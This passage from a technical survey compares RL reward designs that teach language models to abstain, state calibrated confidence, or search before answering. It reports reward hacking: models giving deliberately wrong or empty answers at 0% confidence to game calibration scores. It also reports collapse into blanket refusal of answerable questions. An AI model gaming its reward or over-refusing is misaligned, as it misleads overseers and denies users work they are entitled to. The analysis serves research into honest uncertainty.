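| Qwen, NaturalQuestions | 11.9%, 5.1% | 26.3%, 24.2% | 0.8 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 39.2%, 8.6% | 51.7%, 17.4% | 1.4 |
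| Qwen, BioASQ | 25.2%, 7.0% | 43.0%, 21.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 83.6%, 8.2% | 87.2%, 10.5% | 1.6 |

KARL made the models less cautious, so they gave more correct answers and more wrong ones in every case. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, KARL scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, but with a penalty of 3 it scored higher in only two. On NaturalQuestions, Qwen's error rate was nearly five times as high with KARL as with the fixed reward, and fewer than half of the extra answers were right.

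Most of the improvement seems to come from the exploration stage. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's reward from the start, Llama got 36.0% of NaturalQuestions right and 14.0% wrong, close to its results with the fixed reward. When the exploration stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining. It didn't start again in the calibration stage, because its groups contained no abstentions to reinforce. Gao and colleagues didn't report a run that followed the mixed exploration stage with the fixed three-way reward, so we can't tell how much KARL's reward adds in the calibration stage.

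### When KARL misjudges what the model knows

One correct answer in a group of responses is weak evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge. The table shows how often KARL would count a question as solvable if the model attempted an answer in every response.

| Chance that each answer is correct | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
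| 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99% |
| 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

At q = 30%, a group of eight nearly always contains a correct answer, so KARL penalizes abstaining even though 70% of the answers are wrong. If seven of the eight responses are answers, the combined GRPO updates favour answering whenever q is above about 22%, compared with 50% under the fixed reward. This probably contributes to KARL's higher error rates. The problem would be worse in training on multiple-choice questions, where eight random guesses among four options include a correct one 90% of the time.

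Grading mistakes can have a similar effect. If the grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, about 13% of groups with seven wrong answers and one abstention will appear to contain a correct answer, and KARL will penalize the abstention in those groups.

KARL can also underestimate what a model knows. If a model mostly abstains, a group may contain no correct answer to a question the model could often get right. KARL then rewards the abstentions, which makes later attempts even rarer. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this with groups of four, where Llama abstained on 56.8% of NaturalQuestions and got 32.2% right. With groups of eight, it abstained on 40.6% and got 42.7% right. Increasing the group size to 16 made little further difference.

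The difficulty of the training questions matters too. On questions that Llama initially got right about 10% of the time, training with KARL worked about as well as on the standard set. On questions it got right about 90% of the time, nearly every group contained a correct answer, so training gave the model little incentive to abstain. When tested on NaturalQuestions, it abstained only 0.5% of the time and got 51.0% wrong. Easier questions may prevent collapse, but if they are too easy, the model won't learn to abstain.

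### Rewarding confidence that matches agreement

Another way to estimate what a model knows is to check whether its answers agree with one another. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) does this with a method called FISCORE. The model always gives an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention.

During training, the model responds to each question ten times. A smaller language model groups answers that mean the same thing, by checking whether each one implies the other. The reward for each response is

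R = w_c R_c + w_a R_a + w_f R_f.

The confidence reward R_c is 1 if the response says "sure" and at least five of the ten answers, including its own, agree with it, or if it says "unsure" and fewer than five do. Otherwise it is 0. The accuracy reward R_a is 1 for a correct answer, and the format reward R_f is 1 for a response with the right layout. The weights w_c, w_a and w_f were 1, 4 and 2, and only responses with the right layout could earn the confidence and accuracy rewards.

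Suppose a model names Coca-Cola's juice brand as Minute Maid six times, Simply twice and Fanta twice. The reward is higher if it labels the six matching answers "sure" and the other four "unsure". A correct answer earns the accuracy reward under either label, so a model that labels every answer "unsure" still gets feedback on its answers. The fix proposed by Che and colleagues also makes the model answer every question in training, but has it report its confidence as a number.

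Without the accuracy reward, the model abstained on almost everything, because it could earn the full confidence reward by giving low-confidence wrong answers and labelling them "unsure". Blanket refusal can therefore arise even without a penalty for errors.

FISCORE has a single training stage, but the choice of questions can still affect how often the model abstains. An and Xu trained on 15,000 questions from Pararel, a factual dataset, after removing those on which the model's answers varied little. They found that questions with little variation could bias the model towards abstaining too rarely.

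The FISCORE experiments didn't include a fixed three-way reward. The closest comparison was GRPO with each question labelled as known or unknown according to how widely the model's answers varied. The score measured how well the trained model kept answering questions it originally got right and abstained on those it originally got wrong. On three datasets that weren't used in training, FISCORE scored 4 to 12 points higher out of 100 with both Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Pararel itself, it was slightly ahead with Llama and slightly behind with Qwen, and R-Tuning beat both methods.

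An and Xu designed this measure because an existing reliability score, which Gao and colleagues use, can favour wrong answers. If a model knows none of the answers on a test, that score gives it 0 for always abstaining but 0.25 for guessing wrongly half the time. But An and Xu's measure can hide a large loss of correct answers. On NaturalQuestions, Llama's share of correct answers fell from 37.1% to 21.7% after FISCORE training, counting "unsure" answers as abstentions. KARL raised the share for both of its models, although it trained on questions from that dataset.

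Ten samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. An answer that the model gives 40% of the time meets the cutoff of five in about 37% of sets of ten, and one that it gives 60% of the time misses it in about 17%. The smaller model may also treat two wordings of the same answer as different. If each wording then appears in fewer than five samples, FISCORE will reward "unsure" on a question the sampled model can answer.

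More samples wouldn't help when a model is consistently wrong. If eight of the ten responses repeat the same popular misconception, each of them earns one point more for saying "sure" than for saying "unsure". Their accuracy reward is zero in both cases, so it can't teach the model to express doubt about that answer. It can only make a different answer more likely, and only if at least one of the other responses is correct.

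## Scoring a stated confidence instead of a refusal

During training, a developer can require the model to answer every question and state the probability that its answer is correct, instead of rewarding refusals. The reward depends on both the answer and the stated probability. After training, a separate rule shows the user "I don't know" if the stated probability is below a threshold.

Wu and colleagues switched to scoring a stated confidence when random thresholds in the prompts failed, and Che and colleagues propose it as the remedy for blanket refusal.

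### Proper scoring rules

Let c be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A scoring rule is proper if a model whose answer is right with probability q gets its highest expected score by reporting c = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

The simplest rule gives a score of 1 − |Y − c|, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This rule isn't proper, meaning that a model can sometimes raise its average score by misstating its confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 70% earns 0.58 on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.70. A model trained this way would learn to report 100% whenever the chance is above 50% and 0% whenever it is below.

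The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950, squares the difference. In the form 1 − (Y − c)², where higher is better, its expected value is

q[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − q)(1 − c²) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = q, so an honest report gets the highest expected score. At q = 0.7, an honest report scores 0.79 on average, and a report of 100% still scores 0.70.

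The logarithmic score for an answer given with confidence c is log c if the answer is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong. It is also strictly proper, but its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1.

| Stated confidence | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Logarithmic, right | Logarithmic, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
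| 99% | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

The Brier score penalizes an error at 99% confidence only slightly more than one at 90%. The logarithmic score penalizes it twice as much as one at 90%, and the penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. The logarithmic score therefore gives a model a much stronger reason to distinguish 90% confidence from 99%, which matters if a user sets a very high confidence threshold. But a single wrong answer or grading mistake can then produce an enormous update to the model.

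### Why calibration alone isn't enough

Scoring rules for forecasts assume that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. A language model can, because it chooses the answer whose chance of being right it then estimates. If its stated confidence equals that chance, q, its expected Brier score is 1 − q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 1 when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model asked for the capital of France could therefore get full marks by answering "banana" with 0% confidence.

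A model that reports its confidence honestly scores lowest, at 0.75, when q = 0.5. Below that point, it can raise its score by giving answers that are less likely to be right and lowering its stated confidence to match. Che and colleagues remove this incentive by adding α points for a correct answer. The table shows the expected total for a model that reports its confidence honestly.

| Correctness weight α | q = 0 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 | q = 1 |
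|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.56 | 1.96 | 2.44 | 3 |

The total changes with q at the rate α − 1 + 2q. Without a correctness reward (α = 0), this rate is negative for every q below 0.5. At α = 1 it is positive except at q = 0, where it is zero, and at any larger α it is positive everywhere. The correctness reward doesn't depend on c, so an honest confidence report still scores highest.

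On questions that a model almost never gets right, a weight of 1 rewards improvement less than a larger weight does. Raising q from 0 to 5% adds 0.0025 points at a weight of 1 and 0.0525 at a weight of 2. At a weight of 1, a model that states 0% confidence gets the same score whether its answer is right or wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a model they had already trained for accuracy and rewarded it only for its Brier score, with no separate reward for correct answers. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was perfect by the usual measures.

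No finite weight completely closes this loophole for the logarithmic score. At a weight of 1, an honest model's expected total is negative when q is below about 65%, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which the model sees up to five random draws from five options and predicts the next one. The prompt allowed an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer nearly every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right.

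On ordinary factual questions, however, the logarithmic version kept answering and got 59.5% right, close to the Brier version's 62.1%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the loophole's effect depends on the data and the size of the model. The toy prompt also mentioned the loophole, whereas a model answering ordinary questions would have had to discover it.

### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The prompt asks for four tagged parts in a fixed order: reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A separate format reward encourages the model to include them all. The main reward is

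Y − (Y − c)²,

which is the Brier score with a correctness weight of 1, minus a constant. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. With 20% confidence, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one loses only 0.04.

This reward is closely related to the error penalties used elsewhere. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and counts the model's answer only if its stated confidence c is above t, treating it as an abstention otherwise. As in He and colleagues' evaluation, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. The average score over all thresholds is then exactly half of RLCR's reward. RLCR therefore trains for every threshold at once, weighting them equally on this scale. This puts little weight on extreme caution, since only 1% of thresholds are above 99%.

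Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using 32 responses per question and a version of GRPO with no KL anchor or division by the standard deviation. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one and a third included neither, so the model often had reason to be unsure. They trained another model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

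The table compares the results with those from training on a binary reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

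| Trained on, tested on | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | Untrained | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Binary reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, mathematics | Untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
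| | Binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | Untrained | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| | Binary reward | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Models trained with RLCR lost almost no accuracy on the kind of question used in training, so a correctness weight of 1 seems to be enough in practice. AUROC matters more than calibration error for deciding which answers to withhold. A model that stated its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have no calibration error, but a confidence threshold would release either all of its answers or none.

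The binary-reward model had no training in stating its confidence and nearly always gave a figure above 90%. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty beforehand reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues removed the analysis from the RLCR model, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Removing the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

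One example in the RLCR paper is the question of who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The binary-reward model's answer was Laurence C. Smith, with 100% confidence. The RLCR model's answer was "Dr. David W. Schiedek", with 25% confidence and a comment that he wasn't well known in the field. Both were wrong (the winner was Annick Bricaud), but withholding answers below 50% confidence would have blocked only the RLCR model's.

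RLCR's averages on unfamiliar datasets combine very different results. Its calibration error was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where its AUROC was 0.60, so a confidence threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, RLCR's calibration error was 0.30 and the binary-reward model's was 0.09. Both models were right about 91% of the time, so the binary-reward model, which was always very confident, happened to be well calibrated.

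Training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right worked about as well as RLCR in some cases. On mathematics, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. A version of RLCR that was first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis matched the classifier, but its accuracy on the other five datasets fell to 43.8%. It often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a short instruction to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

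Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy again stayed close to that of binary training, but AUROC rose only to 0.58 for both models.

### Training only the confidence

A developer can also stop a model from gaming the calibration score by holding the answer fixed while training the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had the model generate an answer and then, in a separate step, a confidence from 0 to 10. Training updated the model only for the confidence, so the model could not learn to give worse answers for a higher score.

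Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with PPO, using a logarithmic score with a cap that keeps the loss finite. Calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement gave an AUROC of 0.82 and needs far more computation per question.

They also tested the trained model on two unfamiliar datasets. On MedQA, which contains medical exam questions, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, the calibration error didn't improve, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. As with RLCR, the model's confidence remained informative on new subjects but was much less reliable than on the training data.

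The eleven-point scale limits the choice of threshold. A user who wants answers that are at least 95% likely to be right can only accept those marked 10, and the model cannot express the difference between 95% and 99%. The method also doesn't improve the answers. Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with the Brier score, taking a model already trained for accuracy and training only its analysis and confidence. AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, compared with 0.69 when they trained everything together. They suggest that accuracy training may leave a model's responses too uniform for further training to work well.

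*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains a model's answers and stated confidence together but calculates a separate advantage for each. It compares the confidence stated in a response with a target, which is a weighted average of the share of the group's responses that are right and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If two of eight responses are right and the weights are equal, the target is 62.5% for the right responses and 12.5% for the wrong ones. The group's share makes the target less erratic, and the individual score rewards the model for stating different confidences for different answers to the same question.

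However, the confidence reward is based on the absolute distance from the target, which can bring back the problem with the simplest scoring rule. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With equal weights, the target is about 85% for the right answers and 35% for the wrong ones. Stating 85% every time minimizes the average distance, so the reward encourages overconfidence. Using only the group's share of correct answers as the target would avoid this, but every answer to a question would then have the same target.

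*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's combination of correctness and the Brier score. It also uses the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning, so the training signal doesn't depend only on the confidence it states at the end.

### Che and colleagues' confidence-report experiments

Che and colleagues tested whether scoring confidence would prevent the collapse their refusal reward had caused. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of easy and hard questions with the same RLOO algorithm, but made it answer every question and set the correctness weight to 2. In theory, the confidence can't get stuck the way a refusal can, because the Brier score pushes c towards q with a strength of 2(q − c), which doesn't shrink as the model becomes more cautious.

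In three runs, coverage of questions the model could get right more than 90% of the time rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared difference between confidence and outcome fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and an average squared difference of 0.05. The refusal reward had made both models stop answering within ten steps.

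These runs show that the model kept answering, but they are weaker evidence that its confidence was informative. If the figures cover the same questions, a model that was right 69% of the time could get a squared difference of 0.21 by stating 69% for every answer, and the larger model could get about 0.06 by always stating 94%. High coverage on easy questions doesn't show how many answers to hard ones would also pass the threshold.

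Che and colleagues measured the model's confidence with a linear probe rather than taking it from the model's words. The probe is a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity, after it has read the question, into a number. The researchers say the probe limited the smaller model's results more than the training did, and that stated confidence remains untested in their setup. RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* train stated confidence, but neither used Che and colleagues' mixture of questions.

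Their simulation compares the two designs more clearly, under the same conditions. At a penalty of 4.5 and with the clearest confidence signal, the model trained on refusals answered nothing. The model trained on confidence, with the threshold applied afterwards, answered 44% of the questions and scored 0.194 points per question, close to the best policy's 47% and 0.199.

Another variant gave every confidence below the threshold the same score. The model then had nothing to learn from in that range, its confidence settled at the threshold, and its score after deployment was the same or worse. Training therefore has to give different low confidences different scores, even if the system withholds those answers from the user.

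### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, raises a more basic objection. He gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, multiple-choice questions and asked how confident they were in their answers, without telling them that a second step would follow. Later he showed each model its own answer and asked it either to commit to that answer, which a fictitious user would then see, or to say "I don't know".

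Stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68. The probability the model assigned to its chosen option did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was considerably better at predicting whether the model would commit to an answer than whether the answer was correct. When the models gave their confidence on a labelled scale, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for commitment than for correctness in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For the option probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02.

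A model that commits whenever its confidence passes a cutoff would produce a gap like this even if its confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted commitment but barely predicted correctness. The difference between commitment and correctness also appeared in four reasoning models.

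A threshold on an untrained model's stated confidence may therefore mostly reproduce the model's inclination to answer. This objection is weaker for models trained with a proper scoring rule, because their reward depends on whether the answer was right. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model's stated confidence was also less informative than its token probabilities (0.59 compared with 0.78). Training raised the figure for stated confidence to 0.86, but it was only about 0.65 on unfamiliar subjects, and nobody has shown whether the inclination to answer accounts for the errors on those subjects.

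Kumaran's analysis of the Gemma models offers some support for Che and colleagues' use of a probe. In those models, commitment and correctness corresponded to nearly independent patterns of internal activity, so a probe trained on correctness might pick up information missing from the model's words.

### A number or a refusal

The main advantage of a stated confidence is that one model can serve many thresholds. A quiz app and a hospital could use the same model with different thresholds, and either could change its threshold without retraining the model. A three-way reward with a fixed penalty trains a model for one threshold, and training models to follow a threshold given in the prompt has had mixed success.

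A developer can also correct a stated confidence after training. If answers marked 90% are right only 75% of the time, raising the confidence cutoff for answering may be enough. The correction requires graded questions similar to those users ask, and it works only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. No cutoff would make the RLCR model very selective on SimpleQA, for instance.

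A refusal needs no extra software and keeps the model from inventing an answer. A confidence-trained model still produces the false name along with its 25% confidence. If a developer leaves out the threshold, or shows the number to users who ignore it, the false answer still reaches them. A single confidence score is also hard to apply to a long reply that mixes right and wrong claims. Bani-Harouni and colleagues partly addressed this by training a model to rate each item in a list of answers separately, which cut its calibration error from 0.53 to 0.08.

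Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with a model trained to abstain, which earned 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for an error. On HotpotQA, the abstention-trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. But they told this model never to abstain during the test, so the comparison ignores the refusals it had learned. A fairer test would let that model abstain, count RLCR's answers with a stated confidence below 50% as abstentions, and compare the two scores at an error penalty of 1.

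## Agents that choose among answering, searching and declining

A model that works from memory can only answer or decline, and neither choice changes q, the chance that its best answer is correct. A search agent is a language model that can also query a search engine and read the results before it decides. The results may change q, but searching takes time and money.

### What a search is worth

Without a search, the agent can answer for an expected score of (1 + λ)q − λ or decline for 0. Its better option is worth

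V(q) = max{(1 + λ)q − λ, 0}.

A search costs c points and changes the chance that the agent's best answer is correct from q to some q′, which the agent doesn't know in advance. It can still decline afterwards. Searching therefore pays when

E[V(q′)] − c > V(q),

where E is the average over what the search might find.

Suppose q is 0.5, and the search results are equally likely to raise the chance that the agent's answer is correct to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. At λ = 1, answering now and declining both have an expected score of 0. After the search, the agent would answer at 0.9, with an expected score of 0.8, and decline at 0.1, scoring 0. The search is therefore worth 0.4 points on average. Under binary grading, the search is worth nothing, because the agent would give the same answer whatever it read and be right half the time.

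| Penalty λ | Best score without searching | Average score after searching | Value of the search before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Searching is most valuable at λ = 1, where answering and declining have the same expected score before the search. At λ = 9, even a favorable search result raises the agent's confidence only to the 90% threshold, so searching is no better than declining immediately.

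Most searches can also turn up a better answer. Suppose that whenever the results undermine the original answer, they point to another one with an 80% chance of being right. Under binary grading, the agent's accuracy rises from 50% to 85%, so the search is worth 0.35 points. At λ = 1, it is worth 0.7. Binary rewards therefore give an agent a reason to look for new answers, but not to check an answer it would give anyway.

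If a scheme gives credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors, the deduction for searching has to be rescaled along with the other scores. When abstaining earns 0.5 points and an error earns 0, deducting 0.1 points for a search is equivalent to deducting 0.2 under an error penalty of λ = 1.

### Training an agent to search

In training, the agent writes some reasoning, sends a query, reads the results and repeats this until it answers, declines or reaches a limit. The reward usually depends only on how this sequence, called a trajectory, ends. Standard GRPO gives every step in a trajectory the same advantage, so a correct final answer reinforces pointless searches along with useful ones. If the agent finds the crucial document but misreads it, training discourages the query that found it.

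*ABSeeker* (2026) assigns credit to individual steps, rewarding useful actions in failed trajectories and penalizing redundant or mistaken actions in successful ones. This improved results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions, and the agent's trajectories became longer.

Deducting points for searches can also cause trouble under GRPO. Suppose all eight trajectories for a question end in a wrong answer, and half of them lose 0.01 points for including one search. Because the group has only two different rewards, the size of the deduction cancels out, as the size of a penalty does, so searching gets an advantage of −1 and not searching gets +1. Even a tiny deduction can therefore teach an agent not to search on questions it can't yet answer, which are the ones where it most needs to learn to search.

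*SAAS* (2026) tries to penalize only unnecessary searches. It samples responses from the current model with and without search and compares them to judge whether the question required a search and how much searching was enough. It repeats the comparison during training because a model may learn to answer from memory or to find the evidence with fewer queries.

Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, an agent that other researchers had trained from that model with a reward for correctness. On 80 questions, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know", ReSearch was more accurate than the original model (51% versus 41%) but abstained less often (about 4% of questions versus 19%).

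*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) reports a more direct test that hid every passage containing the answer. The original model abstained on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 training steps with a reward for matching the reference answer, it abstained on 3–14%, depending on the run.

### How AWA-RL rewards declining

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, introduced Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL). A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal r, which varies by question and changes during training:

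1. Before this training, a version of the agent that never abstains attempts each question. Its estimated chance of success is p, with a minimum of 0.05.
2. The base reward for refusing is 1 − p^γ. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ lowers the reward for refusing.
3. During training, the method compares the share of responses that refuse with the expected share, which is the average of 1 − p^γ over the batch. If the agent refuses too often, r falls, at the extreme to −1. If it refuses too rarely, r rises, at the extreme to 1.

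Answering has an expected reward of q, so it is the better choice when q is above r. Before the batch-level correction, this puts the threshold at 1 − p^γ:

| Earlier success rate p | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 45% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 2% |

If the agent's chance of success hasn't changed since the estimate, so that q = p, the break-even point is 50% at γ = 1 and about 24.5% at γ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues instead compare p^γ with 1 − p^γ, which would put it at about 3% for γ = 0.2. But the expected reward for answering is p, not p^γ, because the agent earns its point only when it is right.

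A bigger difficulty is that q changes as the agent searches, while p doesn't. At γ = 1, an agent that finds good evidence on a question with p = 5% should still refuse unless it is 95% sure. On a question with p = 90%, it should answer even if its searches have left it only 11% sure. These thresholds correspond to error penalties of 19 and about 0.1. The harm from an error doesn't depend on how hard an earlier version of the agent found the question, so the reward for refusing would ideally depend on the stakes and leave the agent to judge q from what it has read.

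The batch-level correction can change the threshold considerably. Suppose the expected refusal rate is 25% and a question's base reward for refusing is 0.25. If the agent keeps refusing 50% of the time, r falls to about −0.17, and even a wrong answer scores better than refusing. If it refuses only 10% of the time, r rises to 0.70. In effect, the correction steers the agent towards a target refusal rate. The target is based on the earlier success rates, so it may be too high once the agent has learned to search better.

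Zhang and colleagues also reward the agent for citing the documents needed to derive the answer, and give this reward more weight than the one for the outcome. An agent that refuses will often cite only part of the evidence, so the citation reward may favour answering.

### What the AWA-RL experiments found

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 questions, with groups of 16 and up to 20 turns per question. They tested it on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some runs started from the original model, and others from a version fine-tuned on 5,000 successful trajectories from a larger model. The net scores below use a penalty of 1.

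| Starting model | Reward for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed at 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| Original | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% | −0.1 |
| Original | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed at 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 21.5 |
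| Fine-tuned | Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuned | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned | AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 29.9 |

AWA-RL helped most when training started from the original model. In that setting, a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing should have made the agent refuse only below 5% confidence, but it refused nearly everything. Normalization probably contributed, because a reward of 0.05 has the same effect as one of 0.95 in a group of only errors and refusals. AWA-RL can recover from this because its correction scores a refusal below an error when refusals become too common. Zhang and colleagues didn't report results for a fixed reward with that correction, so we can't tell how much the estimates for individual questions add.

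The advantage was smaller after fine-tuning. At γ = 0.2, AWA-RL answered four percentage points more questions correctly than a fixed reward of 0.2, with about the same number of errors. At γ = 1, it did about as well as a fixed reward of 0.6. With an error penalty of 3, a fixed reward of 0.8 would have the best net score of the fine-tuned agents. Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because they rank agents by SimpleQA's F-score, which, at their best score of 0.585, rewards any answer with more than about a 29% chance of being right.

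They also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training set while keeping a binary reward. When these made up 30% of the training set, the original model learned to refuse 52% of the test questions, but the fine-tuned one refused only 1.8%.

AWA-RL's refusal rate didn't closely track difficulty across the three test sets. On MuSiQue, the hardest, the fine-tuned agent with γ = 0.2 refused 14% of the questions, got 40% right and got 47% wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, refusing everything would have scored better. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same agent refused 34% and got 15% wrong.

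An independent test by Yang and colleagues was less favourable. They gave the released AWA-RL agent questions whose evidence they had removed, using the agent's own prompt, and recorded an abstention rate of 0.0%. They allowed only four searches by default. AWA-RL refuses with the phrase "not enough information", so a grader that looked for different wording could have missed its refusals. If the figure is right, the abstention that Zhang and colleagues measured doesn't carry over even to another test built on the same Wikipedia text.

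### Three other reward designs

Liu and colleagues' method, Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization (BAPO), gives 0.5 points for "I don't know" only if no response in the group is correct. Like KARL, which gives success-based credit without search, BAPO delays most of this credit until accuracy stops improving. Before then, it gives the credit only when fewer than 5% of responses abstain. Afterwards, it still withholds the credit if the group contains many different answers, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

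Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 51.7% accuracy on four test sets when trained using GRPO with only a correctness reward, and 50.5% when trained with BAPO. Selective accuracy, which counts only the questions the agent answered, rose from 51.7% to 57.8%. To check whether the refusals were reasonable, Liu and colleagues gave the agent trained only for correctness five attempts at the questions that BAPO declined. It failed on about 77% of them.

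In a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, a fixed credit of 0.5 for every abstention led to 53.1% refusals, 30.6% correct answers and about 16% wrong ones. BAPO refused 16.8%, got 44.8% right and about 38% wrong. Liu and colleagues call the fixed credit over-conservative, but it gives the higher net score if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.64. Their reliability measure equals accuracy multiplied by one plus the refusal rate. For BAPO's 3-billion-parameter model, answering has a higher expected score on this measure than refusing whenever q, the chance of being correct, is above about 38%.

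Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *MASH*, trained a model to search only when it needed to, and never trained it to abstain. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns less if the model made more searches than the most efficient correct response in its group. After training, they removed the search engine and treated any attempt to search as an abstention. (Pan and colleagues describe this replacement as part of the GRPO training, but it happens only when the model is in use.)

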